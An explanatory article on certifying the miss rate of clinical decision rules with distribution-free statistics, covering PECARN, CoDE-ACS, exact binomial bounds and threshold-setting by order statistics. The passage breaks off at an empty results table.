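# Distribution-free guarantees on the miss rate of learned clinical decision rules

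## What does it mean to certify that a rule misses little disease?

A clinical decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns a patient's findings into a recommendation, such as "scan" or "no scan needed". Eagles, Stiell and colleagues (2008), in *International Survey of Emergency Physicians' Priorities for Clinical Decision Rules*, describe the usual kind as an algorithm that combines three or more items from the history, the physical examination or simple tests. Doctors use these rules largely to spare patients unnecessary tests and hospital stays, but a rule sometimes clears someone who has the disease. Statistical methods can set an upper limit on how often that happens, with a stated confidence and without assuming a particular shape for the data's distribution, even when the rule comes from a machine-learning model that nobody can interpret.

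### A checklist and a score

One of the best-known rules, from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), is for children who have hit their heads but are awake and more or less alert. Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, enrolled 42,412 such children, of whom 376 (0.9%) had a clinically important injury, meaning one that led to death, neurosurgery, more than 24 hours of intubation, or a hospital stay of at least two nights. Doctors nonetheless ordered a CT scan for 35% of the children. Radiation from a scan can cause cancer, and Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, cite an estimated lifetime risk of up to 1 in 960 per head CT.

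Under the PECARN rule, a child of two or older can go without a scan if none of six findings is present: abnormal mental status, loss of consciousness, vomiting, a severe mechanism of injury, signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, and severe headache. Children under two have their own list, which leaves out headache and relies on what an adult can observe, such as scalp swelling or a parent's report that the child is not acting normally.

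The second example is a learned rule that Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023) presented in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*. They trained a model on 10,038 Scottish patients with a suspected heart attack. The model sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs are the blood level of troponin (a protein that injured heart muscle releases), age, sex, the electrocardiogram and several other findings. The resulting system, CoDE-ACS, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the percentage probability of a heart attack.

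A score becomes a decision rule once somebody sets a threshold below which patients are classified as negative. Doudesis and colleagues set it at 3. Of 10,286 patients from other cohorts, 1,299 of whom were having a heart attack, 61% scored below 3 at the first blood test. A lower threshold would have classified fewer people as negative and missed fewer heart attacks, and a certification method works by choosing that threshold.

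### The rates, and how people confuse them

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them have the disease, a prevalence of 10%. An invented rule sorts them as follows.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule positive ("test") | 95 | 360 | 455 |
| Rule negative ("no test needed") | 5 | 540 | 545 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the fraction of diseased patients whom the rule classifies as negative, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, or 95%. Specificity is the fraction of healthy patients whom the rule classifies as negative, here 540 of 900, or 60%. The false omission rate is the fraction of patients classified as negative who have the disease, here 5 of 545, or 0.9%. The negative predictive value is one minus the false omission rate.

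The miss rate and the false omission rate have the same numerator, the five missed patients, but very different denominators, so the two rates can be far apart. CoDE-ACS, whose threshold corresponds to a 3% probability of a heart attack, had a miss rate of 2.1% and a false omission rate of 0.4% in the same external cohorts.

Medical papers often confuse these quantities. Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*, found that 10 US hospitals had mistakenly sent home 19 of 889 patients with a heart attack, a miss rate of 2.1%. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, divided the same 19 by 10,689, which they took to be the number of patients sent home, and offered 0.17% as a correction. But 10,689 was the number of patients in the whole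 study, including those the hospitals admitted, so 0.17% is neither a miss rate nor a false omission rate. The original 2.1% was already correct as the share of heart attack patients who were sent home, which is different from the share of patients sent home who had a heart attack.

### The certificate

Write f(X) for the score that a trained model gives to a patient with findings X, and t for the threshold. The true miss rate at that threshold is

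FNR(t) = P( f(X) < t | the patient has the disease ).

This is a property of the whole population from which future patients will come. Nobody observes it; a study only estimates it. The clinician names two numbers in advance: α, the largest miss rate that is acceptable, and δ, the tolerated chance that the procedure fails. The procedure then looks at a calibration set, meaning patients with known disease status who played no part in training the model, and returns a threshold t̂. The certificate is the statement

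P( FNR(t̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) give this definition for error rates in general and suggest 10% as a representative δ. Statisticians call it a high-confidence or PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, where "probably" refers to 1 − δ and "approximately" to α.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The miss rate is a probability over future diseased patients, while the outer P is over the draw of the calibration set, which is the only random thing in the statement. Suppose a great many hospitals share one trained model and one patient population, and each runs the same procedure on its own calibration patients with α = 5% and δ = 10%. At least 90% of them will get a threshold whose true miss rate is 5% or lower. The others will have drawn an unlucky sample, and their miss rates will exceed 5% by an amount that the certificate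 does not limit. No hospital can tell from its own calibration data which group it is in.

The model f, by contrast, is fixed. Training finished before the calibration patients came in, and the guarantee treats f as a given function, regardless of how it was trained. If the hospital retrains the model, the old certificate no longer applies.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for any distribution of findings and scores, and at the actual size of the calibration set rather than only as samples grow large. The scores need not follow a bell curve. They also need not be accurate probabilities, so a CoDE-ACS score of 3 could correspond to a true probability of 1% or 10% without invalidating the certificate. Even a bad model gets a valid threshold, but one so low that it clears hardly any patients.

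The guarantee still assumes that the calibration patients and the future patients are independent draws from one population (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), which uses learn-then-test to certify clinical decisions, states this condition and adds that the certification set should hold one decision per patient, because several decisions about the same person would not be independent. The disease labels must also be correct. They come from a reference standard, which is the test, panel or follow-up used to determine whether a patient had the disease, and any errors in that standard carry over to the certificate.

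### Only diseased patients count

The miss rate is the fraction of diseased patients whom the rule misses, so the healthy patients in a calibration set provide no information about it. They are used to estimate the specificity and the false omission rate. At the prevalence in the PECARN study, 1,000 calibration children would include about nine with an important brain injury, and only those nine or so would count toward the certificate's sample size.

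Published studies do make this mistake. Doudesis and colleagues also ran CoDE-ACS on 1,571 US patients, 64 of whom had a heart attack, and reported a sensitivity of 98.4%, which is 63 of 64. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that the data leave plausible, runs from 97.7% to 98.9%, roughly what one gets by counting all 1,571 patients as evidence about sensitivity. The exact binomial interval for 63 of 64 runs from 91.6% to just short of 100%, so the data are compatible with a miss rate of 8%.

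### Where α comes from

Nothing in the mathematics supplies α. The usual starting point for thinking about it is a piece of decision analysis by Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Take the simplest case, in which the doctor must treat or not treat and has no further test to order. Let B be what a diseased patient gains from treatment and H what a healthy patient loses by it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. The two are equal at

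p = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H),

and above that probability the doctor should treat. If the benefit to a diseased patient is 49 times the harm to a healthy one, the threshold is 2%.

A test adds an option between treating and not treating. Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, called the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the test's risks outweigh its expected benefit. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A recommendation of "no scan needed" in effect places the patient below the testing threshold.

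For chest pain, Jeffrey Kline and colleagues put the testing threshold at 2%, which Alley and Mahler (2015) report as an acceptable miss rate. But a testing threshold is a probability of disease in a patient whom the doctor is about to clear, so for a group of patients it corresponds to the false omission rate rather than the miss rate. It corresponds only roughly, because a group's average probability can be under 2% while some patients' probabilities are well above it.

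Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) observe in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors have rarely used this approach, because its thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors do in practice. They also show that the formula fails when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, because it then counts the same harm twice.

The alternative is to ask doctors what they would accept. In *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) asked physicians in several countries how large a risk of death, heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart they would tolerate in chest-pain patients soon after discharge. The emergency physician Rick Body writes in *Getting your chest pain evaluation right* (St Emlyn's) that only 40% accepted a risk of 1%, and that the risk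 had to fall to 0.1% before a majority accepted it. Weinstock and colleagues asked the same question at a 2018 conference. Of 509 clinicians, 47% would accept no more than 0.1%, and 29% were comfortable with the 1% to 2% that the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed later that year. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022) asked again in 2021 for *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, and 31% of 126 respondents accepted the College's range, little more than before the policy.

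These answers come from conference-goers who chose to fill in a poll, and Body doubts that the question measures the right thing even in a better sample. He would answer zero if asked what risk of missing a case he would personally take, because a miss threatens a doctor's reputation and licence as well as the patient. The surveys also have the same problem as Kline's 2%. Their questions use the term "miss rate" but concern the risk among patients who go home, so the answers are false omission rates.

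*An international study of emergency physicians' practice for acute headache management* (Perry, Eagles and colleagues, 2015) asked 1,149 emergency physicians how sensitive a rule would have to be before they trusted it to exclude a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The median answer was 99%, and the middle half of answers lay between 98% and 99%. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, so these answers correspond to an α of 1% or 2%. About one in five physicians wanted 100%, which no finite calibration set can certify for a rule that clears anyone.

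### One α, different numbers of missed patients

The difference between a rule's miss rate and its false omission rate depends on how common the disease is. The table below assumes a rule whose miss rate is exactly the maximum permitted. The last column also assumes a specificity of 60%.

| Prevalence | Diseased per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 if α = 1% | Missed per 1,000 if α = 5% | False omission rate if α = 5% |
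|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08% |
| 4% | 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.35% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.92% |
| 16% | 160 | 1.6 | 8 | 1.56% |

The prevalence in the first row is close to that among the children in the PECARN study. The 4% and 16% rows show the lowest and highest heart-attack prevalence among the settings in which Doudesis and colleagues tested CoDE-ACS. An α of 5% would mean one missed child in every 2,000 seen for head injuries, but 16 missed patients in every 2,000 seen in the cardiac setting with the highest prevalence.

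A clinician who starts from a tolerable false omission rate r can work back to α, given the prevalence π and the specificity:

α = r × (1 − π) × specificity / ((1 − r) × π).

With 10% prevalence and 60% specificity, Kline's 2% corresponds to an α of 11%, and the 0.1% that many survey respondents wanted corresponds to an α of about 0.5%. The calculation is only a guide, because specificity depends on the threshold, which depends on α, but this dependence is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

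### A certificate is silent on usefulness

A rule that calls every patient positive is useless, but it has a miss rate of zero and so meets any α with certainty. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that for some error rates no setting may satisfy the chosen α, in which case their procedure returns nothing. For the miss rate, however, calling everyone positive always satisfies α, so a certificate alone doesn't show whether a rule spares anyone a test.

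Rules in real use come closer to this extreme than one might expect. *Updates on aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* reports that the Ottawa rule for subarachnoid hemorrhage caught every bleed in a cohort of 2,131 headache patients, with a specificity of 15.3%. The systematic review *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* pooled several studies and concluded that strict use of the rule would send 76% of patients without a bleed for further investigation.

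Learned rules also lose specificity as the required sensitivity rises. Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*, fitted small sets of decision trees to the PECARN head-injury data. Their method reached a specificity of 42.0% when sensitivity had to be at least 92%. Specificity fell to 23.0% at 94% sensitivity and to 6.4% at 98%. Each test set held only about 75 injured children, so the 6.4% figure is rough, but the decline is clear.

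CoDE-ACS shows the same trade-off in numbers of patients. Lowering its threshold from 3 to 2 raises sensitivity from 97.9% to 98.8%, so it misses about a dozen fewer of the 1,299 heart attacks. It also clears about 1,100 fewer patients at the first blood test, reducing the share cleared from 61% to 50%. So roughly 1% of the patients who scored between the two thresholds were having a heart attack. Under Kline's 2% threshold, these patients could go home, though his figure also covers unstable angina. About seven in ten of the clinicians Weinstock and colleagues polled would have kept them in the hospital.

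## Why does a low observed miss rate prove little?

Rules such as PECARN and CoDE-ACS missed few patients in published studies, but a low number of misses can be misleading for two reasons. The sample may include so few diseased patients that even a poor rule would probably catch them all. Or researchers may have chosen the threshold because it did well on those same patients, so a good result on them was guaranteed.

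### Nine injured children

The French Emergency Medicine Society has recommended the PECARN head-injury rule since 2012, on the understanding that it would be checked in other patients. Lorton, Poullaouec and colleagues (2016) tested it on 1,499 children at three French emergency departments in *Validation of the PECARN clinical decision rule for children*. Nine of the children (0.6%) had a clinically important brain injury. The rule classified seven as high risk and two as intermediate risk, so it missed none of them. It classified 69.9% of the other children as very low risk.

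The rule caught all nine injured children, so its observed sensitivity was 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 66.4% to 100%. These data are barely compatible with a rule that misses a third of injured children. A rule with a true miss rate of 10% would catch all nine with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%, and a rule with a true miss rate of 20% would still do so with probability 13%.

### The exact bound

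The interval comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson (1934) published in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. It applies to a rule that was fixed before anyone looked at the patients. Let p be the rule's true miss rate and suppose the study contains n diseased patients, drawn independently. The number of misses K then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k misses or fewer is

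P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients out of n. This probability falls as p rises, because a worse rule is less likely to produce so few misses. The upper bound U is the value of p at which the probability has fallen to exactly δ. If the true miss rate were higher than U, a count as low as the observed one would occur with probability below δ.

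The bound U is below the true miss rate only when the study produces one of these improbably small counts, which together have probability at most δ for any true miss rate. So U is at or above the true miss rate with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and p.

Statisticians call such a method exact, though its actual confidence is usually higher than the stated level, because misses come in whole numbers. With nine diseased patients, δ = 5% and a true miss rate of 30%, the bound fails only when the rule misses nobody, which has a probability of 4.0%. If the true miss rate is 25%, the bound cannot fail. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes Clopper and Pearson's interval as by far the most widely used exact one, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

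With no misses, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ −ln(δ) / n.

For δ = 5%, −ln(δ) is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and credited the formula to Hanley. It advised using the rule for n above 30. The approximation is cautious because it is always higher than the exact bound, and the difference is noticeable for small n. With 30 patients it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, and with nine patients it gives 33% instead of 28%.

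### One-sided and two-sided intervals

The French interval implies a miss rate of up to 33.6%, rather than 28%, because it is two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which puts the lower limit on sensitivity at 0.025^(1/9), or 66.4%. A certificate sets only an upper limit on the miss rate, so the whole 5% chance of error can go at that end. The corresponding one-sided limit on sensitivity is 0.05^(1/9), or 71.7%. If software prints only two-sided intervals, the relevant end of the 90% interval gives the one-sided 95% bound.

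Papers do not always make clear which kind they report, and some mix the two. Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, tested the rule again at six hospitals in California and Texas. Among children under two, it caught all 42 injuries, and the paper gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of 93.1% to 100%. That lower limit is one-sided; a two-sided interval would start at 91.6%. Among older children, the rule caught 168 of 170 injuries, and the published interval of 95.8% to 99.9% is two-sided. The difference is small here, but it makes the result for younger children look slightly stronger than it would if both intervals were two-sided.

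### What the French study could show

Lorton and colleagues acknowledged that nine injuries limited the precision of their sensitivity estimate. They still concluded that the study had confirmed the rule's good performance, and also cited its negative predictive value of 100% (interval 99.7% to 100%).

Freund and Philippon (2017) objected in *External validation of a clinical decision rule*, a letter to the same journal, that with so few injuries, tossing a coin for each child would still have produced a negative predictive value of 99.6%. The expected figure is 99.4%, the share of uninjured children in the study, because a coin clears a random half of everyone. But they are right that almost any rule has an excellent negative predictive value when a disease is this rare.

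The letter itself, however, confuses the miss rate with the false omission rate. It argues that because clinicians need to know the false negative rate, the negative predictive value matters most. The journal's website shows no reply from the French team. Catching all nine injured children is good evidence that the PECARN rule is more sensitive than a coin flip, which would catch all nine only once in 512 attempts. But a rule that misses one injured child in four would catch all nine about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high.

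The study enrolled only 60% of the eligible children. Hospital records showed an injury rate of 1.3% among the rest, or about 14 injured children, which is more than the study included. Lorton and colleagues also announced a larger validation at nine hospitals. The clinical-trials website Syfrah lists it as completed in September 2018, with an enrollment of 7,871, but its results do not seem to have been published. At the first study's injury rate, it would have included about 47 injured children.

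### The American validations

Kuppermann and colleagues derived the PECARN rule from 33,785 children and tested it on 8,627 others, of whom 88 had a clinically important injury. The rule caught all 25 injuries in children under two and 61 of the 63 in children aged two and over, where its sensitivity was 96.8%, with a confidence interval from 89.0% to 99.6%. The later study by Holmes and colleagues was larger than this test group, with 19,999 children, and Ugalde and colleagues explain in its protocol that they planned the sample size to make the intervals very narrow.

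The table gives upper bounds on the miss rate for each validation, calculated in the same way throughout.

| Validation | Missed / injured | Observed miss rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorton and colleagues, all ages | 0 / 9 | 0% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Kuppermann and colleagues, under two | 0 / 25 | 0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Kuppermann and colleagues, two and over | 2 / 63 | 3.2% | 9.7% | 11.0% |
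| Holmes and colleagues, under two | 0 / 42 | 0% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Holmes and colleagues, two and over | 2 / 170 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 4.2% |

The French study, in which the rule missed nobody, is weaker evidence of a low miss rate than the two studies of older children in which it missed at least one patient. Ranking these results by observed sensitivity would put the weakest evidence joint first. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* cites a proposal that validation studies include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200. Only the study by Holmes and colleagues reached that range.

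The two age groups in the PECARN study together had 2 misses among 212 injuries, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.9% on the miss rate. The emergency physicians whom Perry and colleagues surveyed wanted a miss rate of 1% or 2% from a headache rule. The PECARN rule may well be that good for head injuries, since its observed miss rate across both groups was 0.9%, but data from nearly 20,000 children were not enough to establish this with 95% confidence.

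### A threshold that met its target

All of these calculations treat the rule as fixed. That is reasonable for the PECARN validations, because the researchers had chosen the list of findings using other children. With a learned score, people often choose the threshold using a set of patients with known disease status. They raise it for as long as the observed miss rate stays at or below α, then adopt the last threshold that passes. This clears as many patients as possible while appearing to respect the limit.

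Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this practice in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Their paper concerns any classifier for which one kind of error is worse than the other. In medical terms, the worse error is calling a diseased patient healthy, and their type I error is the miss rate.

One simulation generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 patients who were equally likely to be diseased or healthy. The scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart. The threshold chosen for each data set was the one that cleared the most patients while keeping the observed miss rate at or below 5%. Because the curves were known, the true miss rate at each threshold could also be calculated. It was below 5% for only about half of the 1,000 thresholds.

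They then tried five-fold cross-validation, a standard precaution against overfitting. They split the diseased patients into five groups, computed the miss rate in each group at every candidate threshold, and averaged the five rates. Again about half of the chosen thresholds broke the limit. Cross-validation helps when a model has overfit its training data, but this simulation had no model to train. When the groups are of equal size, the average of the five miss rates equals the miss rate in the whole sample, so the procedure picks the same threshold as before.

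### Why half is what one should expect

Suppose a sample contains 500 diseased patients and α is 5%, which permits 25 misses. Let q be the ideal threshold, the unknown score below which exactly 5% of the diseased population falls. On average, 25 of the 500 sampled patients score below q, but the number varies from sample to sample.

If 26 or more of them score below q, the procedure uses up its 25 misses before it gets to q. It stops at a lower threshold, and the true miss rate is under 5%. If 25 or fewer score below q, the procedure still has room when it reaches q and carries on past it, so the true miss rate exceeds 5%. The threshold therefore breaks the limit whenever the sample contains no more than the expected number of low-scoring diseased patients. The probability of that is

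P( Binomial(500, 0.05) ≤ 25 ) ≈ 55%.

The figure varies slightly with sample size because 5% of n is rarely a whole number, and for samples of around 500 it lies between roughly 47% and 55%. Tong and colleagues prove the formula for any trained model and any continuous distribution of scores, so it doesn't depend on the bell curves in their simulation. In the terms of a certificate, a hospital that sets its threshold this way has accepted a δ of about one half.

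As with a certified threshold, the hospital cannot tell from its own data whether it has been lucky. The procedure stops when the observed miss rate is exactly 5%, so every sample of 500 gives that rate and only the threshold varies. In a validation of a fixed rule, by contrast, the number of misses is random and carries information about the rule.

A larger sample reduces how far the true miss rate exceeds the limit, but hardly changes how often it does. With 50 diseased patients, 54% of thresholds break a 5% limit, and one in twenty has a true miss rate above 12%. With 500, one in twenty is above 6.9%. With 5,000, 52% still break the limit, but only one in twenty is above 5.5%, an excess that few clinicians would worry about. The practice is dangerous mainly where diseased patients are scarce, which is also where observing no misses is the weakest evidence of a low miss rate.

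### The same failure outside medicine

Two studies from late 2026 found the same thing with real data, in software that makes automatic yes-or-no decisions from a model's score. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested several models on six data sets, with tasks such as blocking harmful messages and discarding irrelevant documents. They set limits of 5% to 50% on the false omission rate rather than the miss rate. Simple ways of choosing the threshold, including the one just described, exceeded the limit in about half of the settings. Learn-then-test, which accepts a threshold only with statistical evidence, exceeded it in 7.8%. The test sets had 250 to 1,050 items, so chance in the test data could explain some of the failures under either approach.

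Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, reduced that problem by drawing 2,000 to 10,000 calibration samples in each of 190 evaluations and counting how often the resulting thresholds failed. A threshold failed if accuracy among the decisions that the software makes alone fell below a guaranteed minimum. Thresholds chosen by observed accuracy failed more often than the guarantee allowed in 147 of the 190 evaluations, while those chosen by learn-then-test did so in none.

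Testing the chosen threshold on new patients makes the exact bound apply again, because the rule is fixed before their data are used. Tong and colleagues instead build in a safety margin by setting the threshold at a lower-ranked score among the diseased patients. In their simulation, this kept the true miss rate below 5% with a probability of at least 95%.

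## How can a threshold be set so that the miss rate holds with a stated confidence?

Lowering the threshold makes the true miss rate less likely to exceed α, but the rule then clears fewer healthy patients. The hospital therefore wants the highest threshold for which the chance of exceeding α is at most δ. Finding it takes a short calculation using the number of diseased patients, α and δ.

### The procedure

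The hospital trains the model on one group of patients and keeps n other diseased patients aside for calibration. The model scores these n patients, and the hospital sorts their scores from lowest to highest:

S(1) ≤ S(2) ≤ … ≤ S(n).

Statisticians call the sorted values order statistics. For a whole number r, the hospital uses the (r+1)-th lowest score, S(r+1), as its threshold. The rule classifies a patient as negative if the patient's score is strictly below the threshold. If no two scores are equal, the rule misses exactly r of the n calibration patients.

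The hospital chooses the largest r for which P( Bin(n, α) ≤ r ) is at most δ. This is the probability of at most r misses among n diseased patients when the rule misses each with probability α. Because r depends only on n, α and δ, the hospital can calculate it before running the model on anyone.

### Why the binomial probability is the chance of failure

Assume for now that scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. Each diseased patient then has a rank, which is the fraction of the diseased population with a lower score. A patient with a rank of 0.1 scores higher than 10% of diseased people.

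By definition, a tenth of diseased people have ranks below 0.1, half have ranks below 0.5, and so on. The rank of a randomly drawn diseased patient is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is true of any model and any disease, so the method needs no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution.

The true miss rate at a threshold is the fraction of the diseased population that scores below it. At the threshold S(r+1), this is the rank of the calibration patient who has that score. The n calibration patients have n independent uniform ranks, so the true miss rate is the (r+1)-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. That quantity follows a Beta(r+1, n−r) distribution, whose density at u is

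n! / ( r! (n−r−1)! ) × uʳ (1−u)ⁿ⁻ʳ⁻¹.

The factors correspond to r patients with ranks below u, one at u and n−r−1 above it. The mean of the distribution is (r+1)/(n+1).

The chance of failure follows without any integration. The (r+1)-th smallest rank exceeds α exactly when at most r of the n ranks are α or lower. Each rank is α or lower with probability α, so

P( FNR(t̂) > α ) = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ r ).

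Because this is an equality, a larger r than the procedure allows would push the chance of failure above δ.

### An example with 200 diseased patients

Suppose a hospital has 200 diseased calibration patients and sets both α and δ at 5%.

| Calibration patients missed (r) | Observed miss rate | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
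| 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 58% |

The hospital can allow four misses, which gives a 0.026 chance of failure, but not five, which raises the chance to 0.062 and exceeds the 5% allowance. It therefore sets its threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Because r must be a whole number, the hospital cannot use the full allowance, and its actual confidence is 97.4%.

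If many hospitals did this with their own 200 patients, nine in ten would have a true miss rate between 1.0% and 4.5%. The average would be 2.5%, half of what the clinicians said they would accept. High confidence requires this margin, which shrinks as the sample grows. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, tabulates the permitted number of misses for the same α and δ: 1 in 100 patients, 38 in 1,000 and 463 in 10,000. The observed miss rate can therefore rise from 1% to 4.6%. With fewer than 59 patients, even r = 0 fails the test, and the hospital can certify only a rule that clears nobody.

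### Ties and coarse scores

Many clinical scores take only a few values. One could, for example, score children aged two or older by counting how many of the six PECARN findings they have. Suppose that among 200 injured children, three have no findings, nine have one, and the rest have more. The fifth-lowest score is 1, so the rule clears only children with no findings and misses three of the 200. The hospital could accept a fourth miss, but the next threshold up would give 12.

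The certificate remains valid when patients have tied scores. Let q be the highest threshold whose true miss rate is at most α. The procedure fails only if its threshold is above q, which requires that at most r calibration patients score q or lower. With continuous scores, a diseased patient scores q or lower with probability exactly α. If many patients share the score q, this probability is higher, so it is less likely that at most r calibration patients score q or lower. The binomial formula then gives an upper limit on the chance of failure instead of its exact value.

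This argument depends on the rule classifying a patient as negative only when the score is strictly below the threshold. If the software also clears patients who score exactly at the threshold, the rule in the PECARN example misses 12 children instead of three. Even with continuous scores, the change adds one miss and raises the chance of failure in the 200-patient example from 2.6% to 6.2%.

Coarse scores can also make the rule useless. If five of the 200 injured children had no findings, the fifth-lowest score would be 0, and the rule would clear nobody. Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties and recovers the unused allowance, but two children with identical findings could get different recommendations.

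### A useless model gets a valid certificate

The derivation does not require the score to be related to the disease. Suppose a model gives every patient a random number. A threshold set at the fifth-lowest score among 200 diseased patients still has a true miss rate of at most 5% with 97.4% confidence. But healthy patients' scores have the same distribution, so the rule clears the same fraction of them, 2.5% on average. The disease is therefore as common among the patients the rule clears as among all patients. If 10% of all patients have it, so do 10% of those cleared.

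The training patients may even come from a different population, as Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, so a hospital can buy a model developed in another country and certify it on its own patients. If the model fits the local population poorly, its specificity will be low.

### Tolerance limits

Hulsman traces the mathematics to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits, which contain at least a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. Wilks showed that if the limits are order statistics, meaning values chosen by their rank in the sample, the share of the population between them follows a Beta distribution that doesn't depend on the population's shape. For example, a factory that tests 200 cables can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all its cables are stronger than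 the fifth-weakest one tested.

A certified threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit for the scores of diseased patients. Abraham Wald extended the theory of tolerance limits to several measurements in 1943, and John Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947. Other work from that period dealt with populations with ties.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues applied the same idea to learned classifiers. They work on Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to keep the rate of the more serious error below a limit and, within that limit, to make the other error as rare as possible.

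Earlier methods of this type worked only with particular models. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, set the threshold with order statistics, but only for naive Bayes models, which treat a patient's measurements as independent of one another once the diagnosis is known. Tong and colleagues call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it accepts any method that produces a score, including logistic regression and random forests. It randomly splits the diseased patients in half, trains the model on one half together with all the healthy patients, and sets the threshold with the other half. The healthy patients can all go into training because the certificate does not use them.

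The terminology in Tong and colleagues' paper can confuse medical readers. They call a miss a type I error and label the group that matters more, here the diseased patients, "class 0". Medical data sets usually code disease as 1, and doctors tend to think of a type I error as a false alarm. Applying the algorithm without switching the labels will guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate but not on the miss rate. The scores also run in the opposite direction, with high values for healthy patients, so the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k = n − r. In the 200-patient example, k is 196.

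Tong and colleagues checked the algorithm on data simulated from two populations. From each population they generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 patients, plus a million test cases to measure the true error rates almost exactly. They trained six kinds of model, with α and δ at 5%, and had about 250 diseased patients to set each threshold. For exactly 250, the formula allows six misses and gives an average true miss rate of 2.8% and a failure rate of 3.1%. In the simulations, the average miss rate was about 2.8% for every model and population, and the failure rate ranged from 2.0% to 3.6%.

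With a single random split, the result depends on which patients fall in which half. The algorithm can repeat the split several times and clear a patient if at least half of the resulting rules would clear that patient. In the simulations, five splits reduced the failure rate to 1.4% or less in every case and made the false-alarm rate less variable. The proof covers only a single split, so the evidence for combining several is purely empirical.

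The same paper proposes a chart for users who have no α in mind. For each possible r, it plots the certified limit on the miss rate against a range for the share of healthy patients cleared. With 200 diseased patients, for example, the limit is 4.5% for r = 4 and 5.2% for r = 5. The stated confidence applies to each point separately. If a hospital looks over the whole chart and then picks the most attractive point, it has used its calibration patients to choose α as well as the threshold, and the guarantee does not cover this because it assumes that α was fixed in advance.

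### The neuroblastoma test

Tong and colleagues also tried the algorithm on data from 498 tumor samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of developing nerve tissue. Of these, 176 had been classed as high-risk on clinical evidence. The task was to identify the high-risk samples from 43,827 measurements of gene activity per sample. A miss meant classifying a high-risk patient as not high-risk.

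They set α and δ at 10%, which they judged to be a reasonable limit from the chart for these data. They then repeatedly split the samples at random into 374 for training and calibration and 124 for testing. The text reports 100 splits and the results table reports 1,000, but only 1,000 fits the table's small standard errors.

They compared three ways of choosing the threshold for each of three models. The default threshold minimizes the total number of errors. The naive threshold makes the observed miss rate on the training data equal to 10%. The third threshold is set by the umbrella algorithm.

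| Model | Threshold | Average miss rate in test set | Splits with a test miss rate above 10% | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
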